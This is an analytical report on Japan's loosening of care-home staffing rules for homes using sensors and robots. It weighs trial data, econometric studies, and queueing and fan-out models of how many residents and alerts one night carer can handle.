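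The reporting forms have the same gap. The notice's four survey forms cover time use, wellbeing and functioning, working hours, and stress and motivation, and none is for accidents. The ministry's guide to a related supplement, which rewards homes for using technology to improve productivity, reproduces that scheme's forms, which have fields for wellbeing, functioning, hours, leave, stress and time use, but none for accidents. Japanese homes do report accidents to their municipality under separate rules, so much of the information exists, but nobody has to compare it with the trial results.

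The wellbeing test could pick up some of the harm, since a resident who has broken her hip will probably score lower. But the comparison includes only residents whom the home surveyed both before and after the trial. If she is in hospital or has died by the second survey, her scores are excluded, so the results are most likely to miss the worst outcomes. A home may also leave out residents whose scores fell for reasons clearly unrelated to the trial, and the home makes the initial judgement.

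Adding accidents as a fifth test for each home wouldn't solve much. Suppose a home with sixty residents normally has twenty falls in three months. Chance alone will often move that number up or down by four or five, so a real increase of 20% would be hard to distinguish from bad luck. Fractures are rarer, so changes in their number are even harder to judge. The ministry would have to combine accident figures from all the homes using the exception and compare them with figures from similar homes with ordinary staffing. Homes would need a standard form to report accidents, which would cost very little.

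The tests also can't isolate the effect of technology. If a home installs sensors and hires three cleaning assistants, its care workers may well work shorter hours and spend more of them with residents. The tests don't count the assistants' hours against the home. This is a good way to run a home, but it shows that carers can hand work to other people, whom a country short of workers also has to find.

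### The sixty-resident home again

For the home with sixty residents, the exception cuts the staffing requirement from 20 full-time equivalents to 18 and the average number of staff present from 4.8 to 4.3.

Deducting the same 15% for leave and training as before leaves 612 hours of work a week instead of 680. Keeping one carer on duty for a ten-hour shift every night takes 70 hours a week, so the 68 hours lost are almost exactly one night post.

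If the home keeps two carers on at night, it has 472 hours left for the daytime, or about 4.8 people at a time instead of 5.5, and residents may wait longer for breakfast. If it cuts all the hours from the night shift, one carer looks after all sixty residents nearly every night, instead of thirty. Both options comply with the ratio. The notice doesn't specify which shift should lose the hours, but the home must try out any staffing before adopting it.

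### Why only 27 homes have used the exception

By mid-January 2026, local authorities had reported to the ministry that 27 homes had filed to use the exception. About 6,100 private homes with care billed the insurance system that spring, so fewer than one in 200 had filed in almost two years.

The ministry asked 479 homes why they hadn't filed. The most common reason, given by 39.0%, was difficulty in using several kinds of technology. Almost as many, 38.2%, did not intend to staff at the lower level, and 27.3% found it hard to demonstrate the required effects. Only 6.5% were considering the exception at the time, and 18.2% expected to consider it later.

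Equipment alone can't explain why so few homes use the exception. The higher tier of the productivity supplement requires the same three kinds of device, with sensors in every room, and evidence that hours fell without a loss of wellbeing. In April 2026, 892 private homes with care were claiming it, about 33 times as many as were using the exception. These homes had bought the equipment and met conditions similar to several of the exception's tests.

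The simplest explanation is that most homes don't want to go that low. At the average staffing of private homes with care, a home with sixty residents has about 23 full-time equivalents, three more than the old minimum of 20. Lowering the minimum to 18 helps such a home only if it has lost, or wants to lose, more than three of them. A home that has lost that many may struggle to run the trial, which requires normal staffing and means paying some workers to wait.

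Homes with sensors generally seem reluctant to reduce night staff. In the ministry's survey, 90 of the 2,705 services using sensors (3.3%) had put fewer people on at night, while far more had changed their rounds.

For homes without the equipment, cost is still a serious obstacle. The higher tier of the supplement pays 100 units a month for each resident, or about 1,000 yen, so a home with sixty residents would receive around 60,000 yen a month. Before running costs, it would take twelve and a half years to recover the 9 million yen for sixty sensors, or two and a half years with a four-fifths subsidy. The lower tier pays a tenth as much but requires only one of the three kinds of device, and a single sensor is enough. Half of special nursing homes claim the lower tier and 4.3% claim the higher one. An association of care providers asked for a tier in between at hearings in September 2026,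 according to *基本報酬増求める声* (2026), a report in the Japanese welfare newspaper 福祉新聞.

Only eight homes using the exception had reported working conditions for fiscal 2024. Overtime in these homes averaged 1.33 hours a month and paid leave averaged 12.9 days a year, compared with 4.69 hours and 9.6 days across all homes that claimed either tier of the supplement. But the eight had to show shorter hours to qualify, and homes that are already well run are more likely to apply. The figures suggest that some homes can maintain decent working conditions with lower staffing, but they don't cover what happened to the residents.

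### Loosening the tests

The next revision of care fees is due in fiscal 2027. In February 2026 the government's regulatory reform council asked for easier tests, and in August 2026 the ministry set out the requests in a paper for the council that advises it on fees.

The reform council's best argument is that the direct-care test discourages homes from buying machines that do physical care, which is where the heaviest work is. Suppose a carer works 480 minutes, half of them on direct care. If record software saves her 40 minutes of writing, direct care rises to 55% of her time (240 of 440 minutes), and the home passes. If a machine that turns residents in bed saves her the same 40 minutes by replacing turning by hand, direct care falls to 45% (200 of 440 minutes), and the home fails.

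There is still a case for keeping the direct-care test, because direct care includes talking to residents and noticing how they are, and a home that halved it could leave people very isolated. The reform council wants the ministry to try out machines such as special showers and automatic turning devices first, and then reconsider the test. The deadline for a decision is fiscal 2029, so the test may well survive the 2027 revision.

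Two other requests have a deadline of fiscal 2026. One is to simplify the time diaries, in which staff must assign each ten-minute period to one of 24 categories for five days. This is a burden on the staff whose workload the scheme is supposed to reduce.

The other request is to let homes adjust the figures when working hours rose for reasons unrelated to the trial, such as a longer month or a temporary decline in residents' health. Month length does affect the comparison, since May has 11% more days than February. But the request covers only increases in hours, and a home that compares a long month before the trial with a short month during it can pass without saving any time. Adjusting for residents' health needs more care, because the trial itself might have caused the decline.

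Some members of the fee council have long wanted more evidence before any further easing. In its December 2023 report, the council asked the ministry to check whether homes using the exception maintain safety, quality and working conditions, and to interview frontline staff. It also accepted that other kinds of home could get similar exceptions between regular revisions if trials in several homes run by different providers succeeded first. The ministry's 2026 trials include homes that already use the exception, but the ministry doesn't plan to finish analysing the data until January 2027. Meanwhile, it has asked the council what to do about night sensors, citing trials in which the sensors reduced the time staff spent on care and rounds.

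A 2026 bill on long-term care included looser staffing rules for mountainous areas and places losing population. The argument for easing the rules is that there is nobody to hire there. *公平な介護保険を* (しんぶん赤旗, 2026) reports that several expert witnesses at an upper-house hearing in June warned that the change would add to the load on staff. しんぶん赤旗 is the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the change.

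### One night worker for two dementia units

Dementia group homes face the biggest proposed staffing cut. They must have one night worker for each unit, but in 2021 the ministry allowed homes with three units to have two night workers if the units were next to each other on the same floor. According to the ministry's December 2020 proposal, these homes would also need a safety manual and drills, but not sensors, and would be paid at a separate rate.

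Members of the fee council drew different conclusions. In the ministry's summary of their views from October 2023, one view was that covering three units with two workers had increased physical and mental strain, and that homes should use sensors and robots to relieve it. Another was that the night minimum must not be eased lightly. A third was that group homes could have one worker for every two units, as some other homes do, if technology made up for the missing staff.

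The ministry has now taken up that last idea. In October 2026 it proposed letting more three-unit homes operate with two night workers. On 26 November it went further, as described in 介護ニュースJoint's *認知症グループホーム、2ユニット1人夜勤を可能に* (2026), a report by a Japanese care-news site. Where two units can operate as one, for instance because they adjoin on the same floor, a single worker could cover both at night. A unit has up to nine residents, so one person could be responsible for eighteen people with dementia. The home would need:

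- sprinklers and the other fire equipment that the law requires;
- arrangements with other care providers, local residents or others to respond quickly to a fire or similar emergency;
- medical support that extends through the night, from its own nurse or from nurses at a clinic, hospital or visiting service;
- night monitoring devices, such as bed-exit, motion or door sensors;
- a system that sends the sensors' alerts to staff.

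Eighteen residents per night worker is not high by Japanese standards. A conventional special nursing home may have one worker for 25, and this comparison is the strongest argument for the proposal. But a worker covering two units in a large nursing home usually has a colleague nearby covering the next two, while a night worker in a group home with only two units may be the only member of staff in the building.

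The reported conditions for group homes are also lighter than those for much smaller staffing cuts. A private home with care must run a three-month trial before cutting staff by a tenth, measure wellbeing and stress, and name staff who can arrive within about thirty minutes. Special nursing homes and health facilities must run a trial before cutting night staff by a fifth. The group-home proposal would halve night staff, but 介護ニュースJoint lists no trial, tests or time limit for help to arrive. The ministry could still add them. That day's proposals were questions to the council and contained no payment rates, according to 日本時事新聞's *集合住宅への訪問介護、回数が多いほど単価を下げる案* (2026), an online news report. A lower fee for homes with one night worker would offset some of the saving.

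介護ニュースJoint reports that many council members objected, raising concerns about safety, the quality of care, the load on staff and working conditions. If one resident's condition suddenly worsens while another needs help, a single worker can't attend to both, and a sensor can only alert her to the one she can't reach. With no one to relieve her, she can't take a proper break either. The member representing people with dementia and their families opposed the plan outright, saying it ran completely counter to their wishes.

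Other members supported the ministry. The report doesn't give their reasons, but earlier council debates suggest some. The ministry's record of opinions from October 2020 includes the view that sprinklers in every group home might justify some easing of the staffing rules, and the worry that ageing care workers would make night shifts harder to fill. Group homes are also under financial pressure, and their association told the September hearings that three in ten were running at a loss. A home that can't find a second night worker may have to close a unit and move the residents out.

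The council also heard a suggestion to test how monitoring devices affect safety and care while homes keep to the current minimum staffing. The 2024 notice already provides a design for this test. Two workers would be in the building, one on duty and the other waiting, and the home would only need to add a record of each time the waiting worker had to help.

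## Do the machines free staff time, or take it?

Japan's lighter staffing rules are based on the assumption that a home with sensors needs less human work than one without. In a home short of overseers, the time saved also has to cover the time staff spend on the machines. Most of the evidence comes from Japan, where the government has timed night workers, researchers have watched carers use robots, and a group of economists has compared staffing in homes with and without robots.

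### Minutes saved at night

Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省) ran sensor trials from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2025. In 141 facilities that installed sensors for some residents, or added to those they had, staff recorded what they did for five days beforehand and again afterwards. The time they spent on direct care, rounds and walking fell by about 23 minutes, or 9%. That implies they started at a little over four hours, so the figure is probably per worker per night.

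The ministry reports that in 42 facilities with a sensor on every bed, each worker could handle 38% more residents. In a sixty-resident home with two night workers, that would raise the number per worker from 30 to about 41. This is enough to support the rule that lets a special nursing home of that size have 1.6 night workers, or 37.5 residents per worker, but far too little to support leaving one worker alone with all sixty. The ministry's summary doesn't define "could handle" or report how residents fared when a worker actually had 41.

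In the fiscal 2025 night trial, ten facilities used headsets together with cameras or vital-sign sensors. The ministry scaled the diaries to a ten-hour shift.

| Type of home | Workers in the sample, before and after | Fall in care, rounds and walking |
|---|---|---|
| Special nursing homes | 14 and 13 | 102.3 minutes |
| Health facilities | 5 and 7 | 68.6 minutes |
| Group homes | 41 and 44 | 59.9 minutes |

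When the ministry summed up the trial for its fee council, it quoted the figure for special nursing homes, which is the largest of the three and rests on 13 or 14 people. The results also compare homes only with their own earlier figures, so a change of season, a few healthier residents or the reorganisation of the night's work could account for part of the fall. The workers also knew what the trial was about. The sensors probably saved time, but we can't tell from these trials how much of the change the sensors caused.

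A fall in direct care is also an odd measure of success, because private homes must show a larger share of direct care to qualify for the lighter ratio. It is reasonable to treat the night differently, because opening a sleeping resident's door can wake her. Staff in the trial said that residents slept undisturbed and had more energy. But the ministry's total for direct care combines unnecessary visits with time spent calming frightened residents, so nobody can tell from it which of the two the homes cut. The ministry also planned to measure residents' functioning and quality of life, but its slides for the council report only what staff said about them.

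Workers told interviewers they used the freed time to plan activities, do committee work, prepare the unit and catch up on paperwork. A home that cut a night worker would have to find time for these jobs elsewhere.

The ministry's November 2026 proposal would cut far more staff time than the machines saved in the group-home trial. If the night workers in two units each save an hour, they free two hours out of twenty, while letting one worker cover both units removes ten. Nights have quiet stretches, so the remaining worker might still get through her tasks, but the trial doesn't come close to justifying a cut of that size.

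Some of the most promising time savings came from office work. At three home-visiting providers, the time staff spent drawing up visit schedules fell from 85 minutes a day to 48 after they started using an AI program, though they needed two or three months to get used to it. According to the interviews, the number of visits held up even though several people left during the trial. The sample was tiny, with nine schedulers before and seven after. This kind of program is easy to oversee because someone at a desk can correct the schedule before anybody sets out.

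### The work of looking after machines

The anthropologist James Wright did fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was trying out lifting, companion and exercise robots. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he describes how carers had to set the machines up, move them around and watch them in use. A carer ended up standing beside the exercise robot and copying its movements so that residents would join in, so the robot didn't free the person who would otherwise have led the session.

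Wright studied a single home with robots from the 2010s, but reviews of other studies describe similar problems. In *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care*, Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues (2023) examined 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential homes and found that the robots placed burdens on carers. They also noted that social robots could not yet provide care without a carer's help. Their search ended in March 2022, before language models made robots better at conversation. A robot that talks well may need less prompting from a carer, but somebody still has to charge it, clean it and bring it to the lounge.

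*Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities* (Trainum, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 15 studies of what nursing staff want from robots. Staff agreed that robots should act as assistants and reduce their workload, especially heavy physical work. These studies gathered opinions before the robots were built, so they mainly record hopes. The paper also cites an earlier review of 69 studies of working robots, and in 27 of those studies staff had to help operate the robot. It reports that very few studies have shown any reduction in workload.

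Sensors do better than this. In the health ministry's 2025 survey, 78.2% of services that bought sensors wanted them to make work more efficient, and 66.8% felt that they did. For transfer aids, the figures were 53.5% and 38.8%. Both types did worse at helping homes recruit and keep staff. Of the services that bought sensors, 36.0% had this aim and 21.8% felt some benefit.

Managing the technology takes time too. Among services that had no committee on safety and reducing staff workload, 42.1% gave that workload as a reason for not having one. Of the 1,292 services with no care technology, 36.1% were put off by the training and reorganisation it would need, and 30.0% by the effort of setting it up and maintaining it.

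Even a sensor that stays under the mattress needs some attention. The lighter ratio requires a daily fault check, and if that takes 45 seconds per device, checking sixty sensors takes 45 minutes, about as much as two night workers would save in total at 23 minutes each. A screen that lists the status of every sensor could cut the whole check to a minute or two, so whether the home gains any time may depend on whether the software has one. The ministry's figure of 23 minutes covers only care, rounds and walking, and excludes time spent checking devices, charging phones or looking at a monitor unless workers log it as care.

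### Homes with robots employ more people

Homes that own machines tend to have more staff than homes that don't, though they might be expected to have fewer if the machines took over a large share of the work. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) surveyed Japanese homes in early 2020 and again in 2022, counting monitoring sensors as robots. The first round was probably the January 2020 survey in which the same economists questioned more than 700 managers.

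In a Cato Institute research brief, the three economists report that having 10% more robots was associated with 0.24% more staff and about 0.3% more carers. The link was strongest for monitoring robots. Homes had an average of 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with 3% more carers, or about 1.2 extra carers or nurses. Staff also left less often as homes adopted more robots.

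The results for residents depended on the type of machine:

- Monitoring robots had the strongest link with better care. Homes that adopted them restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers, which develop when someone lies in one position for too long.
- Monitoring and transfer robots both went with more residents, higher revenue and longer waiting lists.
- Mobility robots, which help residents with everyday physical activity, went with more falls.

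ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity, Revenue* (2024), a summary by an American technology-policy institute, reports 26% fewer pressure ulcers, 7% fewer night-time falls, and 2% higher productivity and revenue. The two findings on falls can both be true, since a sensor can alert staff before a resident gets up at night, while a mobility robot encourages people to move. The economists suspect that accidents happen when frail residents use new technology to become more mobile. If so, a mobility robot adds to the overseer's work.

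All of these results are correlations. The economists followed homes over time and controlled for size, management and location, but a manager who buys sensors may also be more likely to make sure that staff turn residents regularly.

### Using subsidies to isolate the effect of robots

Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this problem in *Robots and labor in the service sector* with a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes. Of these homes, 26% had at least one robot and 14.9% had monitoring robots. Homes with robots already differed from the rest. For example, 59.2% were raising wages to keep staff, compared with 45.1% of homes without robots.

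The economists used subsidies because they needed something that led some homes to buy robots for reasons unrelated to how well the homes were run or how easily they could hire. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures paid part of the price of care robots, typically half, up to 100,000 yen each. By 2017, prefectures' plans ranged from no subsidised robots to 1.16 per nursing home.

Suppose similar homes stand on either side of a prefectural border, and only those on one side can get a subsidy for robots. If the homes on that side buy more robots and also have more staff, the robots probably explain the extra staff, as long as the subsidy doesn't affect staffing in some other way. Economists call a factor used this way an *instrumental variable*. Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, an account of the study for general readers, calls it a "geographic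 nudge".

The subsidies influenced purchases. One more planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by about 43 percentage points. The table shows the estimated effects alongside those from a simple comparison that adjusts for the homes' characteristics but ignores the subsidies. An asterisk marks results that can't be distinguished from no effect at the 5% significance level.

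| Difference in homes with robots | Simple comparison | Subsidy method |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more* | 28% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All staff | 6% more* | 26% more |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 3% more* | 8% fewer* |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | 8% more* | about twice as many |
| Homes that find it hard to keep staff | 2 percentage points fewer* | 26 percentage points fewer |

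The economists attribute the much larger effects found with the subsidy method to homes that struggle to hire being more likely to turn to robots. In a simple comparison, these homes' trouble finding staff hides part of the robots' benefit. This is plausible, but the subsidy method could also be picking up the effects of other support. Prefectures paid for the robot subsidies from a broader fund for long-term care, so those keen on robots may have helped homes to recruit as well. The economists allowed for recruitment subsidies, found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without robot subsidies, and got similar results using the plans for 2016.

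This is the best causal evidence available on robots and staffing, but the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. The economists used logarithms in their calculation and read the results directly as percentages. An exact conversion would give homes with robots nearly three times as many care workers on flexible contracts, which is a very large effect given that the robots were often just bed sensors.

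The retention result is also uncertain. Managers at about a third of all homes said that keeping staff was a problem. Robots reduced the likelihood of this by an estimated 26 percentage points, but the plausible range is about 2 to 50. The result also reflects managers' opinions rather than how many staff left. Homes with robots lost fewer care workers, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

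Managers may view monitoring robots more favorably than the people on shift do. In the economists' January 2020 survey, 72.1% of managers agreed that the robots relieved workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 42% of workers who had used such devices said the devices reduced the psychological burden, and 32% said the devices reduced visits to residents' rooms. The questions differed, so only part of the gap may reflect a real disagreement.

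### More carers, but perhaps no more hours

All the extra staff in the subsidy study had flexible contracts, which are often part-time, and the survey didn't record hours. If a home replaces one carer who works 40 hours a week with two who work 20 each, it employs one more person but gains no staff time. Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed. The margin of error for care workers on regular contracts runs from about 27% fewer to 17% more, so total hours could have risen or fallen.

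The mix of staff also affects how well a home can oversee its machines. Engineers Ireland's *Study using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention* reports Lee's observation in the 2025 study that robots were associated with more demand for part-time, less experienced workers and less demand for experienced ones. ITIF reports 3% fewer full-time care workers. A newcomer who works two nights a week may not know that the woman in room 12 walks to the toilet at three every morning, which would help them interpret an alert at that hour. But a larger pool of part-timers gives the manager more people to ring when somebody is ill.

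The homes in the subsidy study also had far more staff than the law required. Special nursing homes employed one carer or nurse for every 1.2 residents, and health facilities employed one for every 1.5. These figures count people rather than full-time equivalents, so they overstate the margin, but special nursing homes average well above the minimum by either count.

So the improvements in care came from a sector where homes typically had more staff than the law required, and where homes with more robots tended to employ more people. A sensor can detect that a resident has barely moved for hours, but a carer still has to turn him. The fall in pressure ulcers suggests that sensors may help when there are enough staff to act on what they detect. It is weak evidence of what happens when a home buys sensors and then cuts staff, as Japan's exceptions allow.

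### Why the savings don't reach the accounts

On 20 November 2026, the council that advises Japan's finance minister on the budget said surveys had found no statistically significant link between care technology and higher productivity or wages. According to 福祉新聞's *介護報酬改定で実態に応じた適正化を* (2026), the council thinks staffing supplements may be the reason. A home that installs technology and then reduces its staff can lose these payments, so it has an incentive to keep the same staffing.

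The council wants the government to lower the supplements and loosen their conditions while maintaining quality. In the longer term, it wants payments to reward results, such as higher productivity and wages, and residents who need less care or return home.

Machines may save time despite the missing link. Fees are fixed, and special nursing homes were about 97% full on average in Eggleston and colleagues' figures, so a home can't bring in more revenue by saving staff time. If carers spend the saved time talking to residents, life in the home gets better but measured productivity stays the same. The subsidy study's finding of no significant effect on revenue growth fits this pattern. If robots led homes to employ 26% more people with no extra revenue, revenue per employee would fall by about a fifth, though revenue per hour worked might not.

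The council's explanation is reasonable but may be incomplete. Few homes with sensors have cut their night staff, and losing a supplement is a good reason not to. But many private homes don't want to staff at the lighter ratio either, and some of their managers may think it unsafe. The lack of a link would also make sense if the machines took up about as much staff time as they saved.

The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If supplements are keeping unneeded staff in place, lowering them could free carers to work in homes that can't find any. If the machines use up most of the time they save, lowering supplements would leave homes with less money and fewer carers, and the machines wouldn't save enough time to make up for the lost staff.

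None of these studies compares the time machines save with all the time they take, or follows residents after a home has cut its staff because of the time saved. The ministry's diaries could supply part of the answer if the ministry reported work on machines separately. But the diaries for the private-home exception use ten-minute blocks, which are too long to record the ten seconds or so a carer spends checking her phone and seeing that a resident has only turned over. To count those interruptions, researchers would need the alert system's log of when each alert arrived and when somebody opened it.

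## How many residents and machines can one person oversee?

The number of residents and machines one person can oversee depends on how often each needs attention and how long that takes. Robotics researchers use these two quantities in a formula for the most machines one person could run. A carer will manage fewer, because alerts overlap, most alarms are false and some problems produce no alarm.

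### Time alone and time attended

The formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, which calls the number of robots one person can run at once the *fan-out*. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to restore its performance.

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

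A robot that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of ten. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine can work without her.

In a care home, each resident and her sensor can count as one machine. Suppose a resident needs nothing for an average of 196 minutes before her sensor sends an alert, and a carer then takes four minutes to walk to the room and deal with it. The fan-out is 196 ÷ 4 + 1, or 50 residents.

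The carer could reach 50 only if she worked every minute of the night and each alert arrived just as she finished the last. Olsen and Goodrich also treat the figure as an upper limit because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing, so each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows.

A longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. Similarly, if staff set a bed sensor to alert them when a resident leaves the bed instead of when she sits up, it will interrupt them less often and the fan-out will rise, but she will already be on her feet when they get the alert.

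Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when she hadn't noticed the problem. Including all the waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

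Even the most automated version lost 36%. Its drones armed and fired unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Another version recommended schedule changes, and its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble.

Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. If they carried over to the care home, the limit of 50 residents would fall to somewhere between 16 and 32.

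### A night shift as a queue

Call centres plan their staffing with a mathematical model of queues. Moeke and Bekker (2020) report in *Capacity planning in healthcare* that the same model suits nursing homes at night, when most requests come at random.

*Workload* is the share of an overseer's time that alerts and other tasks take up. Counting only alerts for now, it is the number of alerts per hour multiplied by the handling time in hours. For illustration, suppose thirty residents produce nine alerts an hour and each alert takes four minutes to handle. The overseer then has 36 minutes of work in every hour, a workload of 0.6.

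She has 24 minutes an hour to spare, but residents still wait, because alerts sometimes come close together. If both the arrivals and the handling times are random, the average wait is:

Mean wait = workload × handling time ÷ (1 − workload)

On average, there are 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, alerts ahead of a new one. At four minutes each, the average wait is six minutes. The chance of waiting more than ten minutes is 22%. The table shows the effect of changing the number of alerts or carers.

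| Night staffing | Alerts per hour | Workload per carer | Mean wait | Chance of waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carer, 30 residents, half the alerts | 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 minutes | 5% |
| One carer, 30 residents | 9 | 0.6 | 6 minutes | 22% |
| One carer, 30 residents, a third more alerts | 12 | 0.8 | 16 minutes | 49% |
| Two carers sharing 60 residents | 18 | 0.6 | 2.25 minutes | 6% |
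| One carer, 60 residents | 18 | 1.2 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Waits grow much faster than workload. A third more alerts makes the average wait nearly three times as long.

One carer with sixty residents can never catch up, because each hour brings 72 minutes of work. The simple formula overstates the backlog because it assumes an endless supply of new alerts. *Identifying good nursing levels*, a study of hospital staffing, notes that the demands on a ward come from a limited number of patients. If residents send no further alerts while they wait, the backlog levels off at about ten residents, each waiting around forty minutes.

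Two carers who share sixty residents are each as busy as one carer with thirty, but their residents wait less than half as long. This is because whichever carer is free can take the next alert. Moeke and Bekker call this pooling and warn that small living units lose the benefit. Pooling is a good reason to let the night workers of two neighbouring dementia units help each other, but not a reason to remove one of the workers.

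Pooling also means a home can't safely cut carers in proportion to alerts. Suppose better software halves the alerts in the sixty-resident home, and the manager removes one of the two night carers. The remaining carer's workload stays at 0.6, but the average wait rises from 2.25 minutes to 6 because she has no one to share the alerts with.

Distance reduces the benefit of pooling. *The M.I.C* (Kooistra, 2026), a Dutch student's design project, describes a dementia home where three carers look after more than 100 residents at night and spend much of the shift hurrying between floors. A free carer two floors away is less help than in the model, and the walk adds to the handling time of every alert.

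### How busy is too busy?

Some residents can wait much longer than the average. In Moeke and Bekker's example, three residents wait 19 minutes, 4 minutes and 1 minute, an average of 8. A better target than the average wait is the share of residents whom staff reach within a set time. *Care on demand in nursing homes* (2014), which used call-button records from a Belgian home, proposes reaching at least 80% within ten minutes. In the earlier example, one carer with thirty residents just misses this target, reaching 78%.

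Moeke and Bekker calculate that two night carers with three-minute tasks could be busy 80% of the time and still come close to the target, which they consider a reasonable choice. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The queue model instead assumes that a carer works equally well however busy she is. So 80% is probably too high for someone who has to judge alarms as well as answer them.

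Night carers also have planned work. If the carer with thirty residents spends 20 minutes of each hour turning people and changing pads, she has 56 minutes of work an hour instead of 36. She can interrupt some of the planned work for an emergency, but she can't leave a resident half-turned on the edge of the bed.

Queues can form even when staff are not especially busy. *The Internet of Things for Aging and Independent Living* (2016) simulated an alarm service for people living at home. Nobody had to queue by day, when more staff were working. At night the longest wait for a free nurse was about five minutes, not including the nurse's travel time.

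### What homes and hospitals have measured

Nine alerts an hour is high for a single kind of device but plausible for a home with several kinds and a call system. Ascom (2024), which sells call systems, reports 53,032 calls in a year at one British care home, an average of six an hour, day and night. Of those calls, 97% were not emergencies.

The table compares devices from four studies. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* tested a bed-exit sensor on older hospital patients. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* examined alarms from sensors that measured hospital patients' heart rate, breathing and temperature. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* tested motion sensors worn by care-home residents. The newest study, *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time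 fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026), used an AI ceiling camera in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The last column scales each result to thirty people.

| Device | People observed | Time observed | Share of alerts that were real | Alerts per hour for 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed-exit sensor | 31 | 328 days | 68% | 0.5 |
| Vital-sign sensors | 39 | 3,999 hours | 48% by day, 32% at night | 0.6 |
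| Wearable fall detector | 9 | 214 hours | 9% (1 of 11) | 1.5 |
| AI ceiling camera | 7 | 6,272 hours | 45% | 0.4 |

One device with these alert rates would hardly trouble a night carer. If the carer received two alerts an hour and spent four minutes on each, the average wait would be about 40 seconds. Alerts from a single well-adjusted sensor are a weak argument against having fewer carers. Planned work, call bells, jobs that need two people, and clusters of alerts are stronger arguments. In the vital-sign study, alarms often clustered on particular days.

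Sorting alerts by urgency would greatly shorten the wait for help in an emergency. Suppose 3% of the nine alerts an hour are emergencies, as at the British home, and software reliably puts them first. An emergency would then wait about 2.4 minutes instead of 6, because the carer would only have to finish her current task. Other residents would wait only a few seconds longer. But if the software classed a fall as routine, the resident who fell would wait behind any emergencies and all earlier requests.

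Measured response times are longer than the model's. In *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, Ali and Li (2020) timed responses to 201 calls in an American nursing home, mostly around mealtimes. The average response took nine minutes, and about half took longer than the home's five-minute limit. In a tenth of cases, staff came, cancelled the call and asked the resident to wait, then sometimes forgot to return. More than 7% of the time, staff learned of a call from the residents themselves, some of whom had gone to their doors and shouted.

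Ali and Li chose this home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, so its responses were probably slower than average. Still, each care assistant had only 8 to 13 residents. Staff were busy with dressing, toileting and meals, which the simple queue model leaves out.

Staff estimates may be too optimistic to replace such measurements. *Perspectives of staff nurses* reports that nurses in four American hospitals estimated their response time at night at 3.4 minutes. Hospitals have more staff than nursing homes, which could explain part of the difference, but nobody had timed these nurses to check their estimate.

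### Why rare events make most alarms false

Suppose each resident has a sensor that detects 95% of dangerous events and has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any hour without one. Thirty residents over a ten-hour night make 300 resident-hours. If one dangerous event happens in that time, the sensors will probably detect it, but they will also give about 15 false alarms (299 × 0.05), so about 6% of the alerts will be real.

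Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of alerts that are real from 6.0% to 24% and save the carer about twelve trips a night. A sensor that caught every event but still had a 5% false-alarm rate would raise that share only to 6.3%.

The result also depends on which alerts count as real. Residents get out of bed often, so a bed-exit sensor can be right most of the time, as the hospital study found. But most people who get up at night are in no danger, so an accurate alert can still send a carer to someone who doesn't need help.

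Falls are much rarer. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls per nursing-home resident per year, or about one every 5,150 hours. The six residents who fell in Kamo and colleagues' study had 74 falls, about one for every 85 hours of recording. This high rate is a large part of why 45% of the camera's alerts were real.

If the camera gave false alarms at the same rate in an ordinary home, thirty residents would produce about two a night. It would detect roughly one real night-time fall a month, so only about one alert in 75 would be real. Ordinary homes probably have more falls than they record, but even if they had three times as many, fewer than one alert in twenty would be real. Residents without Parkinson's might cause fewer false alarms, so a home would have to test the camera on its own residents.

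High accuracy in a laboratory reveals little about this problem. *Night-Time Monitoring System (eNightLog) for Elderly Wandering Behavior* reports accuracy above 98.8% for a bed-exit detector, but its laboratory tests included thousands of deliberate bed exits. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from November 2026, lists a wearable prototype that was 100% accurate when seven people acted out 35 falls and 70 harmless movements. A third of those movements were falls, whereas almost no movements in a care home are.

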